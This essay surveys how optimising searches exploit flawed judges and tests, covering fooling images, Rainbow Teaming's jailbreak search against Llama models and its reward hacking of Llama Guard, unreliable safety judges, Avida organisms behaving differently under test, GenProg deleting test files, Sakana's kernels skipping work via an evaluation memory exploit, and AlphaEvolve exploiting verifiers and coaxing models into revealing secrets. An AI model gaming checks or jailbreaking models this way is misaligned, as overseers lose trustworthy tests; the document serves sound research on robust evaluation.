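In 2014 no generative model could handle ImageNet well enough for a test. Researchers have since built generative image classifiers, but the evidence on how well they handle unfamiliar images is mixed. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports significant advantages on realistic shifts in the data, but also that running such models takes an impractical amount of compute. By contrast, when *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested shifts to snow and a cartoon style, a generative classifier lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy, while two discriminative ones lost 7 and 5. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) reports that generative classifiers beat an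 older family of discriminative networks on one deliberately difficult set of images, but that the paper's own generative classifier had no noticeable advantage on other shifted sets.

These comparisons test whether a classifier still picks the right class for an altered picture. Nguyen proposed using p(X) to reject pictures that belong to no class, and accuracy scores don't measure how well that works.

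### Attempts at repair

The obvious remedy is to train the network on the images that fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against a first network, added them to the training set as an extra class of fooling images, and trained a second network on the enlarged set. They then evolved new images against the second network. They used the pattern encoding throughout.

For digits, they built fifteen networks this way, fourteen of them retrained. By the end, fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The networks still classified real digits about as well as before, but each new search fooled the latest network too. The median confidence was above 97% for twelve of the fourteen retrained networks and above 72% for the other two. A team that patched a filter after every batch of errors could likewise end up with a filter that handles all the known cases while a search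 keeps finding others.

On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence score from 88.1% to 11.7%. The extra class held 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class, and retraining failed to prevent fooling without that imbalance. The error rate on the original test photographs stayed at 42.6%. The researchers suspect that retraining worked better here because pattern-encoded images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

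To find out what the new network had learned, the researchers showed it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on Picbreeder. It put 45 of them (64%) in the extra class, so it had learned, at least in part, to detect pictures made with this encoding, whether or not they depicted anything. This works well for sorting photographs, but an open-ended search that made pictures with the encoding and used a filter repaired in this way would lose much of what it was looking for. How well the repaired network would cope with another encoding is unknown.

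The other repair was to use several networks, in the hope that different networks make different mistakes. The transfer tests give that some support. Of the pictures evolved against one ImageNet network, 64.4% got the same top label from a second network that differed only in its random starting values, although just 6.1% got at least 99% confidence from both. Agreement was lower between different designs. AlexNet gave the same top label to 20.7% of the pictures evolved against GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. These rates are far above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance among 1,000 classes, but the second network still gave a different top label to about four pictures in five.

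The second classifier had played no part in the search, however. When Nguyen and colleagues scored each picture by the mean confidence of three networks, evolution needed only 4,000 generations to reach 90% or more in 231 of the 1,000 classes. The median was 65.2%. One easily fooled network could not have produced the high scores in those 231 classes, because a mean of 90% requires at least 70% from each network. Two of the three had nearly the same design, so a more varied group might have been harder to fool. Still, the contrast suggests that a second classifier catches more of these images when the search isn't optimising against it.

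### Did diversity matter?

The fooling images do not appear to depend on MAP-Elites' search for variety. In the paper's only sentence on this, Nguyen and colleagues report the same results with ordinary evolution aimed at a single class, though they do not show the data. They chose MAP-Elites, which keeps a varied archive, because it covers all 1,000 classes more efficiently.

Other evidence also suggests that any strong selection on the classifier's output is enough to find such images. The same researchers used gradient ascent, which calculates how to change each pixel to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen class and repeats this until the confidence is high enough. This method has no population or archive, yet it produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that were classified with 99.99% confidence. The search in *SPOOF* is essentially a greedy hill climber, which accepts only improvements.

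MAP-Elites also did not reward difference here in the sense that matters for the four-step argument. It stored a picture when the classifier gave it high confidence for some class, regardless of how different it was from the pictures already stored. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a search can end up in a classifier's blind spots without anyone intending it, and that confident errors can be easy to find, but it is weak evidence about the effect of novelty pressure.

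An archive may matter more when the target is harder to reach, because offspring can jump from one cell to another. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) note in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that evolution with a single objective fails to re-create known pictures from Picbreeder, and that adding quality-diversity search helps. A particular recognisable picture is a small target, whereas AlexNet's blind spots were evidently so large that search with a single objective would be enough to find them. Variety might therefore help find the blind spots of a good filter, which are small and lie off the direct path, but the 2014 experiments did not include such a filter.

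The evolved pictures show errors passing down a lineage. Many of them descended from one another, and closely related classes ended up with similar pictures. In one run, the classifier accepted one type of picture as three kinds of lizard and another type as three kinds of small fluffy dog. Other runs found different pictures for the same classes, so the classifier could be fooled in many ways for each class, and chance determined which ones a search found.

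### The innovation engine

The same three researchers built a second project on this combination, which they called an innovation engine. In *How Automating Evolution Could Give Machines Imaginations*, Clune told Vice that an evolutionary "artist" would produce endless variations and a neural-network "judge" would pick out the interesting ones. He hoped such a system might one day design robot gaits, computer chips and aircraft wings.

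According to Lehman, Risi and Clune's *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, the first version combined parts already described, with MAP-Elites as the search, the 1,000 ImageNet classes as cells, the pattern encoding, and a classifier's confidence as the score. Much the same search was therefore used to show both how networks fail and how they might drive creative work. An orange shape on blue that suggests a starfish is a mistake in a recognition task but can be a success as art. Pictures from the first version were accepted into a juried student art exhibition, which took 35.5% of submissions, and won an award there.

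Lehman and colleagues extended the engine to three-dimensional objects. The program rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the six confidences to get its score, so a single bad view lowered the score sharply. With five views at 95% and one at 10%, the mean is about 81% but the product is under 8%. In the better of two long runs, 18.2% of the classes reached an average confidence above 85%.

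Twenty-three people then ranked pictures of these objects by how well they matched a named class. Their rankings broadly agreed with the classifier's, and pictures evolved for some other class never ranked first. The classifier's score clearly reflected, at least partly, what the objects looked like. But the participants knew the class in advance, and the questions covered only classes in which evolution had done well, so the study does not show that people would have identified the objects unaided. The study also did not compare the six-view product with a single view, so it does not show whether a stricter test gives more reliable results.

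The researchers raised the scores significantly by letting the background colour evolve, which shows how readily such a search uses irrelevant cues. They reasoned that if the fish in a network's training images were nearly always in water, the network might not recognise a fish without a blue background. This is convenient in an art project, but in a safety filter it would mean that a candidate could improve its score by changing only its surroundings.

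### A repeat with vision-language models

Earle and colleagues recently used vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, as judges. They rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its visitors with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model started from a picture in a shared archive or from random ones, chose parents for 20 generations, and published one picture for later sessions to build on. The model was given a general description of the site but no target. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions.

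In one set of runs, the researchers gave the sessions up to 1,000 different personalities, written by another model, to make their choices more varied. The archives became more varied, but 10% to 20% of the pictures in them were dense, uninterpretable patterns, usually grey, which hardly occurred under any other setting. Earle and colleagues call these "something like adversarial attacks", and their project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), compares them to the fooling images of 2014.

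The patterns also did well on one of the study's measures of diversity. A model writes a caption for every picture, and the researchers measure how widely the captions spread. With 1,000 personalities the score was 0.734, about the same as the 0.730 for the archive that people bred and higher than the 0.696 with no personalities. Entirely random choices scored 0.692, so noise alone does not produce a high score. A system that relied on this measure to reward novelty would have rewarded these archives, including their uninterpretable patterns.

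This is closer to novelty pressure than the 2014 work because the patterns appeared when the researchers pushed for variety, although they did so by varying the judges' tastes, not by rewarding difference directly. They did ask for novelty in another setting, where the model could see its whole session and had to explain how the picture it published differed from those it had seen in the archive. Those runs scored better on diversity than most runs with shorter memories, and their pictures were often abstract and busy. Because the researchers combined the longer memory with the request for novelty, the study can't show which was responsible.

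The task also had no right answer, so calling the patterns errors is a judgement about taste. The quality of the judge seems to matter. The patterns drifted further towards fine-grained noise when two smaller Gemini models were the judges, and became entirely noise with two open-weight Qwen models. Earle and colleagues propose captioning each pattern many times. If the captions agree, the pattern probably suits one personality, but if they vary, it may suit several that each interpret it differently.

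## Quality-diversity red-teaming and the classifiers that scored it

Red-teaming language models offers a clearer test of a judge than breeding pictures does, because a second classifier or a person can also check whether a response contains content the model should have refused. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used quality-diversity search to red-team language models, and several of their experiments show how reliable the classifiers that scored the search were.

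### The search and its scorers

The search looks for prompts that make a chat model, called the target, give an unsafe response. Its archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten prompt styles. A second language model, the mutator, rewrites a parent prompt to fit a cell chosen in advance. The target responds to the new prompt, and a third model, the judge, compares this response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The cell keeps the prompt that produced the more harmful response. The judge votes several times, with the two responses in both orders, because such models tend to favour one position. The rest of the loop is the same as in MAP-Elites.

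Two other models then classify the results to measure how many prompts in the archive succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-4 checks whether a response is unsafe in any way, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, checks whether it violates the risk category of its cell. In the standard runs, neither model determined which prompts entered the archive, and Llama Guard's score only influenced which cells the search tried next. After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against two less cautious models.

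Four of the researchers also labelled 100 responses by hand. They judged 70% unsafe, while GPT-4 judged 66% unsafe and Llama Guard 77%. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, while the researchers agreed with one another 83% of the time. Samvelyan and colleagues concluded that both models were good substitutes for human labellers.

The two models disagreed more when the target was harder to break. The researchers repeated the search with two sets of standing instructions for Llama 2-chat 7B, one asking it to be helpful and the other also stressing safety:

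| Instructions to the target | Success by GPT-4 | Success by Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% |
| Be helpful | 82% | 93% |
| Be helpful and safe | 51% | 74% |

The gap grew from 3 percentage points to 23. Perhaps a cautious target gives more borderline responses, which classifiers judge differently. The hand-labelled sample included responses given both with and without the safety instructions, so its agreement rates don't show which model was more accurate in the last row.

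### When Llama Guard decided admission

In all these runs, the search selected prompts by the judge's preferences. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a version that selected them by Llama Guard's score. A new prompt replaced the current one in a cell if Llama Guard gave the response to the new prompt a higher probability of being unsafe. They compared this version with the pairwise judge, using Llama 2-chat 7B as the target.

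Success rose when measured by Llama Guard, but was lower than the judge-based version's when measured by GPT-4. The researchers also read the prompts and found them lower in quality. They describe the result as overfitting to Llama Guard's scores and a sign of reward hacking. Reward hacking is the reinforcement learning term for objective hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to check.

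GPT-4 checked whether responses were unsafe in general, while Llama Guard checked whether they violated a risk category. This slight difference is unlikely to explain the result, because a response that really violates a risk category should also count as unsafe. If Llama Guard had been right about the extra successes, GPT-4 should have counted most of them too.

Because Llama Guard's score can't exceed 1, the search soon reached the maximum in most of the archive and then made few updates, whereas the judge-based search went on replacing prompts even after it had filled the archive with successful ones. If a harmless but alarming response scores 0.999, a truly harmful one that scores 0.998 can't displace it, so the prompt that produced the harmless response keeps its cell and remains available as a parent. A pairwise judge can still prefer the harmful response. The experimenters did not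 trace lineages, so it is unknown how often these misjudged prompts were used to produce new ones.

Pairwise comparison is less useful for a safety filter than this success suggests. It ranks two candidates but does not determine whether either is acceptable, and the first prompt to reach an empty cell enters without any comparison. The judge is also a language model that makes errors. The prompts found using it did well on two measures that the search was not optimising, which is reassuring, but the judge and the two models behind those measures could share some mistakes.

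The experiment was small. It had one target, no hand-labelled responses, and different starting prompts from the main runs, so its success rates are not comparable with theirs. Both versions used the same kind of archive, so the difference between them comes from what the search selected on. The comparison therefore can't show whether seeking variety made Llama Guard easier to fool.

### Errors that accumulate without an archive

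Selection on a judge's verdict can collect the judge's errors even when nothing rewards variety. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic safety judges against 6,642 human labels of red-teaming responses. One of the methods it covers draws up to 10,000 responses to a request and keeps the one that a judge considers most harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly flags only one harmless response in 10,000. The chance that 10,000 independent harmless responses include at least one that it flags is then

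1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The researchers corrected each method's reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of responses it flagged that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the sampling method had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

They also studied two closely related methods, one of which used a judge's score as feedback during its search. For responses from one target, they calculated how often a judge called JailJudge would score a random harmful response above a random harmless one. The figure was 64% for the method without feedback and 48% for the method with it, where guessing gives 50%. This result would be expected if feedback steers a search towards responses that judges score incorrectly, but the comparison covers only one judge and one target.

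Across all the methods, four judges, including a later version of Llama Guard, did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. These results seem to conflict with the 78% to 81% agreement in *Rainbow Teaming*, but the samples differed. Samvelyan and colleagues drew theirs at random from finished archives, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and then balanced the harmful and harmless ones. This removed most easy cases, such as plain refusals. A classifier's accuracy on an ordinary sample may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on candidates that have already passed a similar test, as every candidate in an archive behind a filter has. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

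### A perfect score that experts did not confirm

In their cybersecurity test, Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that made a model write insecure code or help with a cyberattack. They stored the prompts in an archive, a grid that crossed ten categories of attack tactic with ten ranges of prompt length. Two language models together classified each response as malicious or benign, following the method of the CyberSecEval benchmark, and the search selected prompts based on that verdict. Human experts then assessed one archive per target model.

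| Target | Success by automatic judge | Success by human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 100% | 80% |

The search had filled every cell with a prompt that passed the automatic judge, so the judge's score could no longer reveal its errors. The experts considered between 6% and 20% of its verdicts wrong. Most of the prompts worked, so this failure is less severe than the unrecognisable images of 2014, but a filter would be a poor safeguard if a fifth of what it let through should have been blocked.

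The two targets with the largest gap were also the two models that made up the judge. Models may be more likely to misjudge their own responses. But these two were also the larger targets in their families and may have been harder to break, which would have made the search depend more on the judge's mistakes. Four targets are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The experts assessed only prompts that the search had selected, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from selection and how many the judge would have made anyway.

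### Success and variety pull apart

The standard search discards a new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's, which removes about 24% of the mutator's output. This rule is a mild form of novelty pressure. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed it, the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became more alike. Their self-BLEU, which measures how much the word sequences in a set of texts overlap, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had reused its most effective prompts in many cells.

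Near-copies could fill different cells because the search assigned each prompt to a cell before the mutator wrote it, and nobody checked afterwards that the prompt belonged there. The researchers chose this design partly to avoid relying on a classifier that might sort prompts wrongly. But without that check, a full grid doesn't show that the mutator followed the 100 different instructions it received.

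Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, did check. They defined 154 cells from 14 risk categories and 11 styles, and had language models decide where each prompt belonged. Coverage is the share of cells with at least one prompt, whether or not the prompt succeeds. They compared Rainbow Teaming with methods that train a language model to write attacks, including their own:

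| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model before reward training | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| The same model after training for success only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Training the attacker for success alone reduced coverage on all three targets. Wang and colleagues instead gave the attacker a risk category and a style, and its reward was the product of three probabilities: that the response was unsafe, that the response fell into the requested category, and that the prompt had the requested style. With all three at 0.9, the reward is about 0.73. If the style is wrong and its probability falls to 0.1, the reward drops to about 0.08, so a successful prompt with the wrong category or style gets little reward. They also trained four attackers on different parts of the grid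 of categories and styles, and kept past prompts sorted by category and style.

Rainbow Teaming scored low partly because Wang and colleagues gave it raw benchmark prompts to start from, while the trained attackers got an improved set. Their own method also had an advantage because the coverage measure resembled its reward. When an independent model relabeled the styles, their method still led on a combined score of variety and harm. However, they left the harm scores unchanged, and a version of Llama Guard had supplied both those scores and the reward.

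The choice of behaviour descriptor matters as much as the reward. Some methods reward distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that one such method, and another that seeks variety without this reward, produced prompts whose embeddings were far apart but which were concentrated in a few categories of harm. A search that rewards this kind of distance may mostly find new wordings for one weakness. Such a search would be a narrower threat to a safety filter than the four-step argument assumes, although new wordings alone can get past a filter that looks for particular words.

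Attacks can lose variety when an attacker and a defender train against each other. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported that a common reinforcement-learning method tends to make the attacks more alike, and that two recent remedies did not resolve this. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) later reproduced the loss with a different defender and a reward for success only. The measure was the average embedding distance between attacks written for the same harmful request, divided by its value before training, so 1 means no loss.

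After 24 updates to the attacker, the spread of the attacks in the three runs had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 times its original value. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two runs, the spread first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original value before falling.

Part of the loss reflects length, because attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to lie closer together in the embedding. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to between 28% and 32%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results. The study documents the narrowing but doesn't isolate its cause, because Tava trained no comparison attacker with a reward for variety or against a fixed defender.

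Together these results suggest that a search selecting only for success tends to find a weakness and return to it. Adding pressure for novelty makes the search cover more of the space, with some loss of success. Behind a safety filter, that pressure would produce a wider range of errors instead of many copies of one, and the wider range is harder for a developer to spot and repair.

### Does reusing the archive help?

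Samvelyan and colleagues compared their full search with two reduced versions. One generated each prompt from scratch, without the archive. The other used the archive but kept each prompt's variants in the same cell as the original. The full search beat both, so reusing old prompts and moving them between categories both helped.

In a separate search for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, they also tried writing questions from scratch instead of drawing parents from the archive. The share of cells filled fell from 97% to 90%, and average performance fell from 0.91 to 0.79 out of 1. Self-BLEU rose from 0.50 to 0.60, which means the questions were also less varied.

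This supports the argument's claim that an accepted candidate helps the search reach other regions. These lineages passed on whatever made a prompt work against the target. A feature that fooled the judge could presumably spread the same way, but neither comparison measured that.

### Why a fixed test overstates a repair

The archives can also serve as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 15 archives containing 1,500 prompts that targeted Llama 2-chat 7B. They fine-tuned the model to refuse the prompts in 12 archives and tested it on the 300 prompts in the other three. The attack success rate on these held-out prompts, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

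They then ran the search again on the repaired model. After 2,000 iterations, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. That was less than half the original 92%, but the held-out test alone would have made the problem look almost solved.

The number of attempts alone could produce a gap of this size. If every new prompt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts at a cell would be 1 − 0.997ⁿ, which reaches 39% at about 165 attempts. A run of 2,000 iterations with at least 16 prompts each averages 320 or more attempts per cell, or about 240 after the similarity rule removes some. This is only an illustration, since real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. But it shows that both figures can be true of the same model, because a held-out test estimates how often a typical prompt succeeds, while an archive keeps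 the best of several hundred.

The held-out prompts also closely resembled the training prompts. The same search had produced both sets against the model before fine-tuning, so both concentrated on the weaknesses that were easiest to find in that model. Fine-tuning removed those weaknesses, and the renewed search could look for the remaining ones.

Yun and colleagues found a similar gap between two search methods. Their own method periodically fine-tunes the target on the prompts found so far and then restarts the attacker, which must look for new weaknesses because attacks on the old ones no longer work. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on prompts from this method and another on prompts from an existing method, then tested each copy on the other's prompts. The existing method's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the first copy, while the new method's prompts succeeded 31.28%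 of the time against the second. Fine-tuning on the narrower set therefore left many weaknesses that the broader search had found.

Across four targets, models repaired with the new method blocked 99.7% of the prompts from all the methods compared, but this too was measured on a fixed collection of prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues' experience suggests that a new search against those models would probably find more prompts that they fail to block. They expected their own model to become more robust with further rounds of search and fine-tuning, which seems likely, but they reported only one round. In the 2014 work on digits, fourteen rounds of retraining did not stop new searches from fooling the classifier.

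Running the search again is the better way to measure a repair to a safety filter, because a test set built from an earlier run shows only whether the filter now recognises the old errors.

### Errors as the goal

These searches selected for failure in every cell thousands of times, so a 92% success rate is not an estimate of how often an ordinary open-ended search would get past a filter.

Most of the figures also concern a chat model's refusals. A chat model has to answer harmless requests helpfully as well as refuse harmful ones, and refusing is one of many behaviors it learned in training. A filter has a single task and can reject anything doubtful. Robustness varied widely even among chat models. With four tries per prompt and Llama Guard as the judge, archives evolved against Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, while archives evolved against Mistral 7B succeeded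 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B. There is little reason to expect the success rate against a filter to match either figure.

The Llama Guard experiment and the cybersecurity test are closer to the case of a safety filter, because the classifiers' mistakes were unwanted. The researchers were looking for harmful responses, but some of those the search found were harmless and had only been labelled harmful by a classifier. These classifiers erred by labelling harmless responses unsafe, whereas a safety filter fails by labelling unsafe content safe. Llama Guard already flagged more responses than people did on the hand-labelled sample, so the search may have exploited a mistake that the classifier was prone to make. A search that needed "safe" verdicts would have to find the opposite mistake, which a cautious classifier may make less often.

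## Fixed tests that evolving programs passed without meeting their purpose

The judges in the image-breeding and red-teaming experiments were trained models. A filter can also be ordinary code that runs a program and rejects it if its output differs from the right answer. Evolving programs have also passed such tests without doing what the tests were meant to ensure. The gaps in these tests were mostly easier to describe and fix than a classifier's.

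### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

In the Avida system, small self-copying programs called digital organisms evolve by competing for a computer's resources. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria used these organisms to study life under a high mutation rate. Some mutations let an organism perform tasks that speed up its code, so it copies itself sooner. Others make it more robust to damage from later mutations. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to remove every mutation that raised the copying rate.

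His filter tested each mutant when it arose. The system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population.

Copying rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, but then rose. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs and to copy quickly everywhere else. The rule rejected only mutants that copied faster than their parents, so organisms that didn't copy at all during the test passed.

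Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising, because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time, at random. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability p each time. It passes the test with probability 1 − p and later benefits with probability p, so it does both with probability p(1 − p). This probability is highest at p = 1/2, where a quarter of such organisms pass and then copy themselves faster. Testing each mutant ten times would have cut the pass rate at p = 1/2 to about 0.1%, but an organism with p = 0.1 would still pass about 35% of the time.

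Ofria's second test complicates the earlier distinction between random and systematic errors. If a filter errs at random, a parent that passes by luck doesn't make its offspring more likely to pass. In Ofria's test, whether an organism passed was also random, but the organism's code set the odds, and its offspring inherited that code.

The fix that finally worked was to track copying rates along each lineage and eliminate, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The rule now applied to what organisms did in the population, so behaving differently in a test no longer helped. A safety filter can't always use this solution, because a program that leaks a password has already done harm by the time anyone measures it, whereas an organism that briefly copies itself too fast does no damage.

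The story is a first-hand anecdote without figures. The paper's organisers picked it and 31 others from 90 submissions, partly because they were surprising. The story is good evidence that a filter can select for behaviour specific to the test, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Repairs that satisfied the test suite

The same collection includes three cases from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. Candidate repairs that pass more tests have more offspring.

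In one case, a faulty program was meant to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another case, a limit on processor use led to programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

The third case involved tests that compared each program's output with a target stored in a file. Many perfect scores suddenly appeared because one candidate had deleted the target files, and without them the test gave full marks to that candidate and all its peers. In the four-step argument, a filter's mistake spreads from parent to offspring, but here unrelated candidates passed because one had damaged the test itself.

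Each of these gaps can be described briefly, in a way that suggests how to fix it. For instance, a complete test of sorting checks that the output is in order and contains exactly the items in the input. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs in all three cases.

### Fast GPU programs that skipped the work

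In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented an evolutionary search for faster GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a chip designed to do many calculations at once. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system used language models to translate 250 operations from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. The system accepted a kernel if its numerical results matched those of the PyTorch version within a tolerance.

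The search then tried to make the accepted kernels faster. It showed the language models up to five of them, ordered from slowest to fastest, asked for four new proposals and tested those in turn. Finished kernels went into an archive, which supplied examples for related tasks.

Lange and colleagues reported that 186 of the 250 operations ran at least as fast as in PyTorch, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those, and that a few ran 50 or more times faster. The headline claim was a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Outside analysts could not verify the speed-ups. Sakana then said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in some cases. The company's post of 22 February, two days after the date on the paper, credits an outside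 reader with identifying the problem, and is reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*.

Sakana used KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common exploits, and one of them shows how a memory exploit can work. The kernel does nothing. If the test has just computed the right answer with the reference version, and the kernel's output occupies the same memory, the right answer is already there and the comparison succeeds. Doing nothing is also extremely fast, so a search that selects for speed will strongly favour it.

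Such a test compares the numbers correctly, but the tester is wrong to assume that the candidate produced them. A tester who knows this can overwrite the memory before the candidate runs, or run the candidate before the reference.

Two other tricks on the list produce correct results but defeat the purpose of the task. Some candidates call existing library routines instead of containing a new kernel, and others contain a new kernel but never use it. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write kernels by reinforcement learning, and added strict rules about what a submission may contain when the model similarly copied the reference implementation. Selection for speed was evidently enough to produce such tricks, even without an evolving archive.

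The Stanford lab responded with more robust tests and a guideline for judging whether a claimed speed-up makes sense. The guideline is useful because a GPU can only do arithmetic and move data so fast, even if a kernel passes the correctness test. A large speed-up can still be legitimate. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, but n² are enough if one of them is diagonal (zero everywhere off its main diagonal). A kernel that skips the zeros can therefore be many times faster than one that doesn't, and diagonal multiplication was among the operations for which Sakana reported its largest gains.

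Wrongly accepted kernels could also have affected more than their own scores. The search used accepted kernels as examples for new ones, and Sakana released a dataset of more than 17,000 "verified" kernels, suggesting that others could use it to train specialised models. An error in the check could therefore affect another system that never ran the check.

### Loose verifiers in mathematics

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite programs that search for mathematical objects. An evaluator scores the object each program finds, and the model then rewrites the higher-scoring programs. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of 67 problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report a "cheating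 phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluators they had written.

Their clearest example is a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges. A graph's edge density is the share of pairs that are joined, and its triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The problem is to find the lowest possible triangle density for every edge density. Alexander Razborov had already proved the answer, which is a curve.

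AlphaEvolve had to supply descriptions of 100 very large graphs. Each graph gave a point on a chart of triangle density against edge density. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area scoring better. The search soon achieved a smaller area than that under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a valid answer.

The evaluator's mistake was to join points with straight lines. A graph with edge density 1/2 can have a triangle density of 0, and one with edge density 2/3 can have a triangle density as low as 2/9. Halfway between them, at edge density 7/12, the line joining those two points gives a triangle density of about 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives a minimum of about 0.119. The true curve lies above the line there, so the evaluator gave credit for graphs that can't exist, and AlphaEvolve chose its points to make the region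 between the lines and the curve as large as possible.

The repair used two facts about the true curve: it never falls as edge density rises, and its slope is never more than 3. From each point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area under all of these lines. With the same two points, the lines at 7/12 have heights of 2/9 (about 0.222) and 3 × 1/12 = 0.25. The evaluator uses the lower height, but both are above the true minimum. To score better, a candidate has to include a real graph with an edge density near 7/12. The new evaluator can underrate a set of graphs but never overrate it, and the search using it converged on the correct curve.

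Few tests can be fixed this completely. The researchers also had an unusual advantage in finding the flaw because they knew the best possible score. On an open problem, where that score is unknown, a result slightly better than the record could be a discovery or an exploit.

Other flaws came from approximation. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, the evaluator estimated integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong. They say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, whose integrals are simple sums. They didn't return to that problem, but the restriction worked well on related ones. In another problem, they compared a fast verifier that rounds its numbers with a slower one that calculates with exact fractions, which is more reliable but leaves time to test fewer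 candidates.

Degenerate answers were also a problem. Terence Tao, one of the paper's authors, wrote in a blog post, copied on neonvagabond.xyz as *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in verification code. In one of his examples, it searched for a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The first verifier accepted approximately equal distances, so a polygon could pass if its corners were squeezed close together. The published version fixes the polygon's overall size and divides its error by the square of its shortest side, so a shortest side of 0.001 multiplies the error by a million. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three equidistant corners, but none with four.

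These repairs took expertise. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later project with AlphaEvolve, lists designing tests whose scores "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" as one of the mathematician's remaining tasks.

### When the test contains a language model

Georgiev and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the evolved program could query a language model during its evaluation. These experiments allow an unusually direct comparison between a learned component and exact code, because the search system was the same.

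In the first test, the program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could pay either to see the function's value at a point or to ask a simple question of a model that had been given the function. The researchers tested each program on about a hundred functions, with several questions for each, so they could afford only a very cheap model, which they told never to reveal the function. AlphaEvolve eventually found questions that made the model reveal it anyway, and the best programs then competed on how quickly they could obtain it.

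The researchers restricted the model to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the model from writing out the function, because the code discarded everything else it wrote. The model still often made mistakes on complicated functions and difficult questions.

The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three doors hiding prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Three models played guards who answered truthfully or falsely according to fixed rules. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should always win $110, but it averaged only $83 because the cheap models couldn't reliably follow the logic. Clearer wording of the questions raised the average to $94. The search then found wording that got the models to abandon their roles and tell the truth, which raised the average to $110. Comments in the evolved code describe this as an attack on the simulation.

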